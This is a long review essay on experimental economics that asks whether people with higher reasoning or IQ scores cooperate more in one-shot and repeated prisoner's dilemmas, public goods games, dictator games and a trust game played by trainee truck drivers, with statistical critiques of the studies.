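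The higher scorers' early accuracy may be due more to the sorting than to insight. They played only with one another and cooperated less, so a student who expected everyone to defect would have been right more often in their sessions. Expecting a partner to make the same choice as oneself also works better in a group of similar people.

Students almost never cooperated with someone they expected to defect. In the one-shot games, such choices made up 1.5% of all choices by the less generous students and 2.8% of those by the more generous. In the ten-round games, they made up less than 6% for both groups.

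A pessimistic student could therefore defect without being selfish. Suppose a student values each euro the partner gets at half a euro of their own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 30 to this student and defecting 28. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 14 and defecting 15. The student should cooperate only if the partner's chance of cooperating is at least one in three. In three of the four groups, cooperation dropped to zero at some point between the fifth and ninth one-shot games, so even a student this generous would soon have had reason to defect. Higher scorers may have cooperated less partly because they recognized sooner that they had reason to defect.

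The regression controls for students' expectations, but measures them differently in the two kinds of game. It uses the student's estimate of how many players would cooperate in the one-shot games, because the partner kept changing, and whether the student expected their own partner to cooperate in the ten-round games. Expecting the partner to cooperate multiplied the student's odds of cooperating by about 200 in the first ten-round game. In the one-shot games, raising the estimated share of cooperators by 50 percentage points multiplied the odds by only about 2.7.

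As a result, the one-shot coefficient may still partly reflect differences in what higher and lower scorers expected. In the ten-round games, the belief control could instead remove too much, because students' beliefs closely followed what their partner had done so far. If higher scorers were better at getting their partners to cooperate, the control would hide part of that advantage. The coefficients of −0.09 and +0.06 therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

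### How firm is the positive effect?

Both coefficients have a standard error of about 0.03. The negative effect is three times its standard error, and the positive one only about twice. The data from the first ten-round game are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a tripling of the odds for ten more points. The evidence that the effect of reasoning changed between the two settings is stronger than the evidence that it became positive, because a difference of 0.15 is large compared with the uncertainty in either coefficient. But students in the same session influenced one another, and each group had only two sessions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than these standard errors. The first one-shot game does not have this problem, because no one had yet seen a partner's choice.

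The positive effect also does not appear in a comparison of the four groups. If each correct answer added 0.06, the higher-scoring groups should have had coefficients about 0.65 above the lower-scoring ones in the first ten-round game. The differences were 0.15 among the less generous students and 0.61 among the more generous. Neither is significant, but with standard errors of about 0.5, the comparison could easily fail to detect an effect of the expected size. In the second ten-round game, both differences were slightly negative, even though the coefficient on the score was still positive. The two analyses can reasonably give different results, because only the score captures differences between students within a group, but a positive effect that appears in just one of them is not firmly established.

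Another problem is that the one-shot games always came first. The experimenters chose this order so that students could learn what the other players were like. The order cannot explain why higher scorers cooperated less in the first one-shot game, but it might explain why they cooperated more in the first ten-round game.

Earlier games can affect how people behave in later ones. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, randomly assigned 96 people at Harvard to repeated games in which cooperation was worthwhile or to games in which it was not. Everyone then played one-shot games, including a dictator game. People who had played the cooperative games were substantially more generous, even towards a recipient who could do nothing in return. The earlier games had much less influence on people who did well on the cognitive reflection test.

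The ten one-shot games in Castellón may have had a similar effect. As cooperation disappeared, lower scorers could have got used to defecting and taken longer to start cooperating in the first ten-round game. Higher scorers would then have looked more cooperative for a while, and the difference would have faded as everyone gained experience with longer games. This explanation fits the results without assuming that lower scorers had any lasting difficulty understanding repeated play.

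The Kellogg experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation. When its participants moved from games with a δ of 1/8 to games with a δ of 7/8, cooperation rose from 18% to 55% in a single round. They also started the longer games no less cooperatively than participants who had played those games first. So a habit of defecting does not seem to carry over much into long games. But the experiment did not compare people by reasoning ability, so the habit could have persisted among those with lower reasoning ability. Reversing the order of the games for half of the Castellón students would have been a better test.

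### Experience and the last round

By the third ten-round game, reasoning scores no longer predicted cooperation. At Warwick, by contrast, higher and lower scorers cooperated at similar rates at first and differed only later. The fixed length may have made cooperation easier to learn in Castellón, because every partnership was certain to last ten rounds, whereas a Warwick game could end after one. But the Castellón students played only three long games, and a difference could have emerged if they had played more.

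Higher scorers may have established cooperation faster within a game. Their rate of mutual cooperation rose significantly between the first and second rounds of the first two ten-round games. This would fit a later experiment on games of uncertain length. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) attributes the advantage of more intelligent players mainly to fewer errors in responding to a partner's actions. By the middle of the Castellón games, however, all four groups had reached similar levels of cooperation.

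Between 40 and 60% of students cooperated in most rounds of the ten-round games. In the last round, cooperation fell abruptly in all four groups, though most still had some cooperators. Higher scorers did not cooperate significantly more than the others in that round, as the conditional-reciprocity hypothesis predicts. But the groups had not differed significantly in earlier rounds either, so the result does not show that higher scorers stopped cooperating more than the others. The fall could also have come partly from sincere conditional cooperators who expected their partner to defect.

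The experiment clearly supports only one of the hypothesis's four predictions, the one about one-shot games, where the gap was negative rather than zero. The last-round result is compatible with the hypothesis but adds little support. The experiment did not test the other two predictions because it did not vary δ or let one player respond to the other's choice. The change between the one-shot games and the first ten-round game is hard to explain if more able people are simply kinder, since these were the same people an hour or so apart. A better grasp of the incentives or more realistic expectations of other players could explain the change, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

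## One-shot games with simultaneous choices

In an experiment in Castellón, students with higher reasoning scores cooperated less when they would not meet their partner again. An earlier experiment in London found the same with fewer students and a single game. Experiments in which people contribute to a common pot or give money away have produced less consistent results, and in some, people with higher ability contributed or gave more.

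### A single choice in London

In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) recruited 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. The participants sat in separate rooms, never met their partners, and chose once between "green" (cooperate) and "red" (defect). The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Half the participants chose in front of a blank screen. The other half saw a video of a young man who was playing the same game and occasionally looked up into the camera. Afterwards, everyone took a 33-question test similar to the Raven test.

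Of the students scoring at or below the median, 53% cooperated, compared with 37% of those above it. In a regression that controlled for sex and the video, each additional IQ point multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 0.957, so ten points would multiply them by about 0.65. The video raised cooperation from 35% to 56%, even though the students' choices were equally anonymous with and without it.

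Kanazawa and Fontaine explain both results by evolution. They argue that our ancestors rarely dealt with anyone anonymously or knew for certain that they would never meet someone again. People therefore find such conditions hard to grasp, and may respond to a face on a screen as if someone were watching. They also argue that general intelligence evolved for handling unfamiliar problems, so more intelligent people should see more clearly that nobody will learn what they chose and that the partner cannot retaliate.

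The conditional-reciprocity hypothesis depends only on the last step of this argument. Duffy and colleagues' model yields the same prediction from habits that people learn during their own lifetimes. But Kanazawa and Fontaine do not report asking the students whether they believed the game was anonymous or what they expected their partners to do. Students who cooperated may have fully understood the game and wanted to be fair. More able students may have defected because they thought less of the other students.

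That second possibility requires some idea of fairness or reciprocity, because a player who only values the partner's points has more reason to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator in this game. By cooperating with a defector, the player loses 1 point and the partner gains 4. By cooperating with a cooperator, the player loses 2 and the partner gains 3.

### How much 68 students can show

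The intelligence test came from the website of the German branch of Mensa, which did not provide norms. Kanazawa and Fontaine therefore assumed that their students had an average IQ of 120 and a standard deviation of 13.27, as college graduates in their twenties do on a different test. This assumption cannot change the sign or significance of the result, but it affects the figure of 0.957 per IQ point. If scores at such a selective university were closer together, each point would have a larger effect. An increase of one standard deviation within this sample multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 0.56, regardless of the norms.

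The comparison of the two halves is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. Twenty of the 38 lower scorers cooperated, compared with 11 of the 30 higher scorers. If ability made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear nearly one time in five. The regression result is only just statistically significant.

It also matters where the gap comes from. The percentages that Kanazawa and Fontaine report for each half, with and without the video, correspond to these numbers of cooperators:

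| | Blank screen | Video |
|---|---|---|
| **Score at or below the median** | 7 of 19 (37%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| **Score above the median** | 5 of 15 (33%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

In the ordinary one-shot game, where the screen was blank, the two halves hardly differed. Almost all of the gap comes from students who watched the video.

This pattern would fit Kanazawa and Fontaine's theory, which predicts that less intelligent people respond more to the video. However, they concluded that the data did not support this prediction statistically. They could not include the interaction between intelligence and the video in their regression because it was almost perfectly correlated with the video. Measuring each intelligence score as a distance from the average would have solved this. When they analysed the halves separately, the video multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 11 among lower scorers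 and left them unchanged among higher scorers, but the estimates were so imprecise that their ranges overlapped.

In the separate analyses, cooperation fell as intelligence rose only in the lower half, where each additional IQ point multiplied the odds of cooperating by 0.79. In the upper half, students with higher scores cooperated slightly more, but not significantly. Kanazawa and Fontaine acknowledge that nearly all their students were highly intelligent and suggest that cooperation would be more common in a sample covering the full range of intelligence. However, they are extrapolating from a decline that was absent in the upper half of their own sample.

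### People who are always selfish

Another approach is to find people who behave selfishly whenever they can and measure their intelligence. For *In Search of Homo economicus* (2014), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues studied 446 residents of relatively wealthy Tokyo suburbs. The participants played games that included a dictator game and, according to Discover Magazine, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved after the other. Thirty-one people, or 7%, always kept everything for themselves. They had high IQs and tended to deliberate over decisions. PsyPost quotes Yamagishi and colleagues as saying that these people were also less impulsive than even the consistent cooperators and used longer-term strategies than the other participants.

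Another 39 people were almost as selfish, but they acted on impulse rather than calculation. So there are at least two kinds of selfish people, and only the calculating kind fits the idea that able people defect because they understand the game. Correlating intelligence with selfishness across the whole sample would mix the two kinds and could show only a very weak relationship.

Most participants in the top quarter of the sample by IQ shared at least sometimes, so the results also don't show that most intelligent people are selfish. Even if all 31 participants who never shared had been in that quarter, they would have made up only 28% of it.

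*Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* suggests that these 31 people might be selfish only when they expect no future consequences, because psychological assessments indicated that the selfish group thought further ahead. This is a reasonable guess, and if correct, it would make this group the clearest example of strategic cooperation. Confirming it would require observing the same people in repeated games.

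### Contributions to a common pot

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members. In one common version, four people get $4 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. Each dollar contributed then returns 50 cents to the contributor and $1.50 to the other three together, so contributing nothing always earns a player the most. But each player ends up with $8 if everyone contributes everything, compared with $4 if no one contributes.

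Lohse (2016) found the opposite of Kanazawa and Fontaine's result in a one-shot game of this kind. People who did better on the cognitive reflection test contributed more. The relationship was strong, but it depended on people having time to think and did not hold when Lohse imposed a time limit. This result is hard to reconcile with the conditional-reciprocity hypothesis, because if reflection helps people see that contributing cannot benefit them, those who reflect best should contribute least.

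*Second Thoughts on Free Riding* (Nielsen, Tyran and Wengström, 2013) reports a large online experiment that sorted people by how they responded to others' contributions. Free riders took longer to decide than conditional cooperators, and a lack of cognitive ability did not explain the difference. Strict free riders had higher cognitive reflection scores than cooperators. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that conditional cooperation is a norm and that free riders need time to resolve a moral dilemma.

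These two results could both be true, even though they look contradictory. Suppose that 40 of 100 high scorers contribute nothing and the other 60 contribute everything, while every low scorer contributes half. The high scorers contribute 60% on average and the low scorers 50%, yet all the free riders are high scorers. Ability would then appear to increase cooperation if the researcher compared average contributions, but not if the researcher looked at the most selfish people.

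Hackinger (2024), in *Cognitive ability and the house money effect in public goods games*, found that only people with low cognitive reflection scores were freer with money they had been given than with their own. Since experimenters usually give participants the money they play with, low scorers may look more generous in the laboratory than they would be with their own earnings.

In a study cited by Kanazawa and Fontaine, Han and colleagues found no relationship between Chinese schoolchildren's intelligence and their choices in a public goods game or a dictator game. But more intelligent children behaved more generously in a complicated bargaining game in which the children swapped roles. This fits the hypothesis, because a child who will soon swap roles has a selfish reason to be fair.

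### Gifts and donations

In Castellón, students with higher reasoning scores gave slightly less in the dictator game. Chen and colleagues (2013) found instead that participants with higher scores on the SAT, the American university admission test, gave more. The recipient in a dictator game makes no choice, so different expectations about a partner cannot explain either result or the difference between them.

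*An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025), the largest study of intelligence and everyday prosocial behaviour, found a clear positive association in Swedish administrative records on 1.2 million people. A person one standard deviation higher in intelligence was 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own an environmentally friendly car, according to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025). The associations remained when Elinder and Erixson compared twins with each other, so family background does not account for them.

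These behaviours differ from choices in a one-shot game. A charity will not repay its donors, but friends and colleagues may think better of them, and other people can see who drives an environmentally friendly car. More intelligent people also tend to earn more, so they can more easily afford to donate. Comparing twins removes differences in upbringing but not in later earnings. The Swedish results are therefore good evidence that intelligent people are not generally antisocial, but much weaker evidence about what they do when nobody can see them or respond.

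*Intelligence and bribing behavior in a one-shot game* (Shaw, Vásquez and LeClair, 2013) found that people with higher IQs were less likely to offer a bribe, even after controlling for their attitudes to corruption. Bribery is a kind of cooperation between two people at the expense of others, so it is unclear whether this shows more cooperation or less.

### Experiments that hurry people or make them wait

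Psychologists have also run experiments that try to change how much people think before they choose. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), David Rand pooled 67 such studies with 17,647 participants. According to his social heuristics hypothesis, people intuitively favour whatever usually benefits them in everyday life, and deliberation adjusts their behaviour to whatever benefits them in the situation at hand. The hypothesis closely resembles Duffy and colleagues' model, in which players combine a default from everyday life with a reading of the game.

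Rand called cooperation "pure" in situations where it could not benefit the player and "strategic" where it could, regardless of the player's motive. The Association for Psychological Science's summary lists 51 studies of pure cooperation and 16 of strategic cooperation. Encouraging intuition rather than deliberation increased pure cooperation by 17.3%, or about 6 percentage points, but made no significant difference to strategic cooperation. The conditional-reciprocity hypothesis predicts the same pattern for ability.

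The studies relied on several techniques, and Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, reviews the weaknesses of each.

- **Time limits.** Some participants must decide within about ten seconds, while others must wait at least that long. But participants can usually think for as long as they like while reading the instructions, and ten seconds is long for an intuition.
- **Cognitive load.** Participants do something else at the same time, such as remembering a string of digits. This can reduce deliberation but not increase it, and some people fail the second task.
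- **Depletion.** Participants first do a tiring task that requires self-control. Researchers disagree about whether self-control really runs out in this way.
- **Priming.** Participants write about a time when intuition or careful thought served them well, or follow an instruction to rely on emotion or on reason. They may guess what the experimenter wants and do it.

The best-known time-limit experiment, by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), did not replicate. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated it in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants, following a plan that Rand had helped to prepare. Participants played the four-person game with $4 each, or a local equivalent. Those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original data, the time-pressure group had contributed 8.6 points more.

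Of the participants under time pressure, 65.9% missed the ten-second limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded everyone who had broken the time rules, as the original researchers had done, the group under pressure contributed 10.37 points more than the group that had to wait. But the exclusion can create such a difference by itself, because it removes slow people from the first group and leaves them in the second. If people who decide quickly contribute about 16 points more than slower people, removing two thirds of the group under pressure in this way produces a difference of 10 to 11 points, even if time pressure changes nobody's choice.

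Pooling more experiments has also reduced the estimated effect of intuition on cooperation. Across 82 experiments using one-shot games with simultaneous choices, with 29,315 participants in total, encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points. Without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason, the effect was 1 percentage point and not statistically significant. A single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

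Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, responded with his own analysis of 91 experiments. He objected to excluding games in which players take turns, and argued that poor designs had hidden the effect. But adding those games back made little difference, and effects were no larger in experiments where more people followed the instructions.

For giving, the average effect is even closer to zero. *Altruism, fast and slow* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) pooled 60 experiments in which 12,574 people divided money between themselves and a passive recipient or a charity. Encouraging intuition changed gifts by −0.015 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.041. Eight of the experiments found significantly less giving under intuition and five found significantly more.

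In the 2024 version of his review, Capraro concluded from a meta-analysis that intuition favours self-preservation rather than cooperation as such. People thinking intuitively avoid being harmed, dislike ending up with less than someone else, and avoid harming others, especially when they might suffer for it themselves.

### Thinking longer and being more able

These results do not settle how ability affects cooperation, because a time limit changes how long a person thinks on one occasion. Ability affects what people get out of thinking, and may also have shaped their education, income and experience of others for decades.

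In Duffy and colleagues' model, a time limit could have no effect even if ability has a large one. Suppose everyday life has taught people that cooperating usually earns 1.5 points more than defecting, while a correct reading of the game shows that it earns 1.5 points less. Anyone who gives the correct reading a weight of more than one half will defect. If time pressure lowers an able player's weight from 0.8 to 0.6 and a less able player's from 0.4 to 0.3, the able player still defects and the less able player still cooperates.

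More able people may also need less time to see that defection earns more. Capraro describes recent theories in which people can apply basic logic intuitively. If these theories are right, time pressure may not stop a capable player from recognizing a dominant choice.

Ability could also change people's default choice. At Warwick, cooperation seems to have become a habit in the high-scoring groups when the games rewarded it. If able people more often have cooperative friends and colleagues, they may come to the laboratory with a stronger habit of cooperating, but also with a better understanding of why cooperating earns them less there. In a one-shot game, the habit would make them more likely to cooperate and the understanding would make them less likely to.

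The time people take to choose also does not reveal how much they are reasoning. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis covering 5,232 people, found that strongly prosocial people were quick to cooperate and strongly individualistic people were quick to defect. People with weaker preferences took longer. Someone may choose slowly just because they find the choice difficult, whatever their ability.

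Lohse's experiment is useful because it both measured ability and limited time. People with high cognitive reflection scores contributed more than others only when they had time to reflect, which suggests that the difference did not come from a fixed habit of generosity. Their reflection increased contributions, contrary to Rand's hypothesis that reflection reduces them.

### The sign and size of the gap

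The two prisoner's dilemma experiments produced surprisingly similar estimates. In London, each additional standard deviation of ability multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 0.56. In Castellón, the figure was about 0.54, assuming reasoning scores there were roughly normally distributed. An effect of this size would reduce a 45% chance of cooperating to about 31%.

The true effect is probably smaller. In London, the difference in average IQ between cooperators and defectors amounts to a correlation of about −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to just above zero. For comparison, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of behaviour in six economic games and found average correlations between −0.18 and 0.26 for the personality traits they examined. If ability matters about as much as personality, an experiment with 68 people will usually fail to detect the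 effect of ability, because it can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.33 or more. Significant effects found in small experiments therefore tend to be overestimates.

The evidence on public goods games and gifts does not support a general claim that people with higher ability cooperate more, or that they cooperate less. Differences in how ability was measured cannot fully explain the mixed results, since higher cognitive reflection scores went with larger contributions in Lohse's experiment and with free riding in the experiment by Nielsen and colleagues. How cooperation is measured seems to matter at least as much. The same test score can relate differently to a choice between two options, an average contribution, the share of people who never give anything, and a donation on a tax record.

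Confusion could also produce a gap in either direction. A player who does not understand the game and chooses at random will cooperate half the time, or contribute about half. Confused players will therefore look kinder than they are if players who understand the game mostly defect, and more selfish if those players mostly cooperate. In London, 20 of the 38 lower scorers cooperated, about as many as random choice would produce.

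Most of these experiments also measured ability at around the same time as cooperation, so tiredness or lack of interest on the day could have affected both. *Does cognitive performance predict one-shot cooperation in a longitudinal design?* (Acem, Isler and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan to avoid this by measuring reflection and fluid intelligence six months before the game.

Like the Castellón result, the London result fits the prediction of a zero or negative gap, but it does not show whether able students defected because they were selfish or because they expected their partners to defect.

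## Truck drivers who could repay a stranger's cooperation

The students in London and Castellón chose without knowing what their partner would do. In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) instead asked roughly 1,000 trainee truck drivers how they would respond, in a game played only once, to a partner who had already cooperated. Drivers with higher cognitive scores repaid more, which makes this the main human evidence against the conditional-reciprocity hypothesis.

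### One game, both roles

The trainees were halfway through a two-week course at a trucking company's school in the American Midwest. They took a Raven test with 36 problems and got about 29 right on average. Each trainee's score was the share of problems they got right.

In the game, each player starts with $5. The first mover either keeps it or sends all of it to the second mover, who can then send back any whole number of dollars from 0 to 5. The experimenters double whatever either player sends. If the second mover also keeps or sends everything, the earnings form a prisoner's dilemma (the first mover's come first):

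| | Second mover keeps $5 | Second mover sends $5 |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover keeps $5** | $5, $5 | $15, $0 |
| **First mover sends $5** | $0, $15 | $10, $10 |

Every driver made three choices: what to send as first mover, what to send back if their partner sent nothing, and what to send back if their partner sent $5. The computer then paired the drivers at random, without telling them who their partner was, and assigned the roles. Drivers also earned extra money for correctly guessing what the others would do.

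### Repaying when nothing follows

A second mover whose partner has sent $5 holds $15. Each dollar the second mover sends back gives the partner two. There is no next round, and the partner will never learn who the second mover was. The conditional-reciprocity hypothesis therefore predicts that able second movers will keep the whole $15.

They did not. After a partner had sent $5, the average second mover sent back $3.73. A longer version of the study from the year before, *Cognitive Skills Explain Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment among Truckers* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2008), puts this average at $3.63 and contains regressions that relate the drivers' choices and guesses to their test scores. They imply the following averages for drivers with 24 and with 33 right answers:

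| | 24 right | 33 right |
|---|---|---|
| Sent back after receiving $5 | $3.45 | $3.78 |
| Expected others to send back after receiving $5 | $3.56 | $3.88 |
| Sent back after receiving nothing | $2.04 | $1.45 |
| Expected others to send back after receiving nothing | $1.99 | $1.49 |
| Expected share of first movers sending $5 | 47% | 53% |

The differences are small, but in a sample this large, neither is likely to be due to chance. Test scores account for about 1% of the variation in what drivers sent back when the stranger had sent $5, and less than 3% when the stranger had sent nothing. Both differences remained when Burks and colleagues controlled for numeracy, age, sex, credit score and willingness to take risks.

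Higher scorers were about as generous overall as lower scorers. Among the drivers, 67% of first movers sent the money. If the two replies are weighted by that rate, a second mover with 33 right answers gave away only two or three cents more on average than one with 24. The higher scorer gave more to people who had cooperated and less to people who hadn't. Someone who simply values the partner's dollars would not make this distinction, because sending a dollar costs the same and helps the partner as much in both cases.

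The drivers also took a test that comes close to measuring the skill at issue. In a game called Hit 15, the driver and a computer take turns adding one, two or three points to a total, and whoever reaches 15 wins. A player who works backward from 15 will see that reaching 11 guarantees a win, as does reaching 7 or 3 earlier in the game. Drivers who were good at this sent less to partners who had sent nothing, but repaid cooperative partners about as much as other drivers with similar Raven and numeracy scores did. If understanding endgames led people to keep the money, the drivers who were good at Hit 15 should have repaid cooperative partners less.

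Higher scorers predicted first movers' behavior more accurately than lower scorers did, though they too underestimated cooperation. They were little or no better at predicting second movers. Their guesses about repayment when the first mover sent $5 were slightly more accurate, but that advantage disappeared once Burks and colleagues accounted for numeracy. The top quarter of scorers also underestimated how much people would send to a partner who had sent nothing.

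### What the first move shows

Higher scorers were also more likely to send the $5 as first movers. Jones presents this as a sign that smarter people start by cooperating, and does not mention attitudes to risk. Kanazawa and Fontaine, who found in their own study that higher-scoring students defected more, say the effect is no longer significant after controlling for risk preference.

The regressions in the 2009 article settle most of this. All of them control for education, age, race, sex, income and personality. For nine more right answers, they imply these increases in the chance of sending the money:

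| Further controls | Increase in the chance of sending $5 | Significant at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 percentage points | 5% |
| Risk aversion | 6.3 percentage points | 10% |
| Risk aversion and expected repayment | 5.3 percentage points | 10% |

Kanazawa and Fontaine are right by the usual 5% standard, but only barely. Controlling for risk aversion shrinks the estimate by only about a tenth and leaves it at 1.96 times its standard error, almost exactly at the threshold. Adding expected repayment brings the total reduction to a quarter. In the 2008 version, a regression that included both willingness to take risks and expected gains still gave a clearly significant effect, although that effect applies to drivers who expected to earn the same whether they sent the money or kept it. So risk preference explains a little of the difference between higher and lower scorers. Most of the difference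 remains, but its size is quite uncertain.

Even a firm effect would be weak evidence of niceness, because a first mover can hope to be repaid. Burks and colleagues point out that sending $5 brought back $7.46 on average, a gain of almost 50%. But second movers also sent an average of $1.70 to partners who had sent nothing. That amount was doubled, so first movers who kept their $5 ended up with $8.40 on average, about a dollar more than those who sent it.

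By the drivers' own guesses, higher scorers would also lose less by sending the money. A driver with 33 right answers would expect to lose about 20 cents, and one with 24 nearly $1.90. Sending the money raised the second mover's average earnings by about $8. At the actual rates of repayment, a first mover who valued the partner's dollars one-eighth as much as their own would therefore have had reason to send the $5. A second mover would have to value the partner's dollars half as much as their own to send anything back, so repaying is much better evidence of concern for the partner than sending first.

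Proto and colleagues cite the first movers as a case in which more intelligent people departed further from the game-theoretic prediction. That prediction assumes that second movers keep everything and that first movers know it. But the drivers who moved second did not keep everything, so a first mover who sent the money may have had more accurate expectations of the other drivers than the prediction assumes.

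### Why would able drivers repay?

Part of the gap between higher and lower scorers could come from confusion. A driver who picked an amount at random would send back $2.50 on average regardless of the other player's move, which is too little after a cooperative move and too much after a selfish one. If lower scorers did this more often, a similar gap would appear even if everyone who understood the game felt the same about repaying. Lower scorers did make more errors in another task, where drivers chose between a lottery and a series of rising sure payments. Those in the top quarter were about 25% more likely than those in the bottom quarter to answer consistently.

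But confusion can't explain why drivers with 33 right answers sent back $3.78. Able people who understood the game and cared only about their own earnings would have sent back close to nothing. That amount is therefore stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the 33-cent gap.

The way the experimenters asked for replies may have encouraged repayment. Drivers stated in advance how they would reply to a partner who sent money and to one who kept it, which could prompt them to treat the two differently. They had also just guessed what other people would send back, and their own replies came close to those guesses. No comparison group replied after seeing a real first move, so the size of any such effect is unknown. But stating replies in advance does not by itself produce repayment. Reuben and Suetens used the same method, and few of their second movers planned to repay when no further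 interaction would follow, although repaying also cost much more in their game.

A third possibility is concern for reputation. Burks and colleagues noted in 2008 that trainees might have treated the experiment as a repeated game if they expected to deal with each other again, since they would spend most of another week together at the school. But the pairing was anonymous, so nobody could have identified a partner who kept the money. If any trainees overlooked this, they would presumably have been the lower scorers, and the mistake would have led them to repay more than the higher scorers, not less.

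The remaining explanations are habit and norms. People usually meet their colleagues and neighbours again, so repaying them makes sense, and someone who has learned to do this may repay a stranger too. In the model by Duffy and colleagues, however, able players rely less on such defaults and more on the game itself, so habit can explain the gap only if able people have acquired a considerably stronger one. This is possible, and Burks and colleagues suggest something similar, that more able people may be better at learning to cooperate in repeated dealings or at picking up norms of reciprocity. Patient drivers also repaid slightly more, although they had no later reward to wait for. This would make sense if patience had helped them form cooperative relationships in the past.

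A person who follows a norm repays because they think they ought to, so reminding them that the game is over would not stop them. More able people might hold such a norm more strongly, or might only apply it more reliably. The second idea resembles goal neglect, in that less able people would more often fail to apply the rule "repay people who cooperate, and not people who don't". Such a rule would explain why the higher scorers' two replies moved in opposite directions. A dislike of unequal outcomes would also explain this, because sending back $5 leaves both players with $10, while sending money to someone who kept theirs leaves the sender with less than the other player.

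Having the same drivers reply to many strangers in turn could help separate habit from norm, because a habit should weaken as the drivers learn that repaying brings them nothing. In this experiment, each driver played only once. No version of the game might continue, either, so the experiment can't show how much more the drivers would have repaid if future interaction had been possible. Able drivers may well cooperate strategically too, but their replies rule out strategy as their only reason, at least among people who know that their partner has cooperated and who can repay at a modest cost.

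### From the game to the road

In a follow-up, *Lab Measures of Other-Regarding Preferences Can Predict Some Related On-the-Job Behavior*, Burks, Nosenzo and colleagues (2016) tested whether the drivers' replies reflected anything beyond the game. They sorted 645 of the same drivers by their second-mover choices and tracked them at work for up to two years. Free riders always chose whatever earned them most. Conditional cooperators repaid partners who had cooperated, and unconditional cooperators sent money either way.

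Reporting a trailer defect by satellite takes a driver a few minutes. If the defect is minor, or the driver has finished with the trailer, the report mainly helps whoever gets the trailer next. The company required these reports but did not enforce the rule, and neither managers nor other drivers could tell who had failed to send one. Free riders sent significantly fewer reports than both kinds of cooperator, even after controlling for the number of trailers each driver had handled. Drivers who repaid cooperation in the game therefore also tended to help strangers more at work when their reputation was not at stake. This supports the second-mover choice as a measure of non-strategic cooperation, but the comparison does not involve test scores, so it does not show that abler drivers sent more reports.

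The researchers also sent the drivers short weekly surveys over the same satellite link. Answering took time, brought no pay and helped only the researchers. Free riders responded only slightly less often than the others, and the difference was not significant. Burks and colleagues suspect that this was because the surveys benefited researchers, while cooperation in the game and the trailer reports benefited fellow drivers. If so, a person who repays a stranger in their own group with nothing to gain from it may still not do the same for an outsider.

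## Last rounds in games of known length

Unlike the truck drivers, who had no later round to think about, players in a game of known length have future rounds and know which one will be the last. If intelligence mainly helped people reason backward from the last round, more intelligent groups should start defecting sooner and cooperate less overall. Jones found the opposite when he compared American universities in 2008. For every 100 points on a university's average SAT score, its students cooperated 5% to 8% more often in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

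### A comparison of universities

Jones compared cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemma experiments from 1959 to 2003 with the average admission test scores of the universities that hosted them. He later corrected and extended the data. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) report in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* that cooperation was again higher where scores were higher.

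A university's average is weak evidence about the students who took part in an experiment. Selective universities may also differ from others in wealth, how well the students know each other, and how researchers run experiments there.

The comparison also can't show how players behaved at the end of a game. Early psychological experiments often lasted hundreds of rounds (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*), so Jones's sample probably includes many long games. In a 100-round game, starting to defect five rounds earlier lowers a group's cooperation rate by only 5 percentage points. Students at selective universities could therefore have stopped cooperating earlier than other students and still have cooperated more on average.

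Two older experiments measured the players' own intelligence. In 1974, Terhune found a nonsignificant correlation of 0.1 between a pair's average intelligence score and mutual cooperation over 150 rounds. In 1999, Segal and Hershberger found a correlation of 0.31 among twins who played 100 rounds against their own twin. But twins normally keep seeing each other, so the last round was not their last interaction.

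### Ten rounds with one partner

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues had 167 students at George Mason University in Virginia play a game with a fixed length of ten rounds. Each student played with one anonymous partner, and the screen showed which round it was. Each player earned $1 from mutual cooperation and $0.25 from mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator earned $1.50, and the cooperator earned nothing. After the games, the students took a Raven intelligence test with 60 problems.

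Cooperation started at 52%, averaged 40% in rounds two to nine, and fell to 23% in round ten. A student's own score barely predicted how often they cooperated. But if both students in a pair scored one standard deviation higher (5.5 problems), the share of rounds in which they both cooperated rose from about 22% to about 32%.

These two results are compatible. Students cooperated in 40% of their choices, which means that in about 36% of rounds one student cooperated and the other defected. A pair can therefore reach mutual cooperation much more often if the two students' choices differ less often, without making many more cooperative choices. Alternatively, students may cooperate more when they have an able partner, whatever their own score. The regressions do not distinguish between these explanations.

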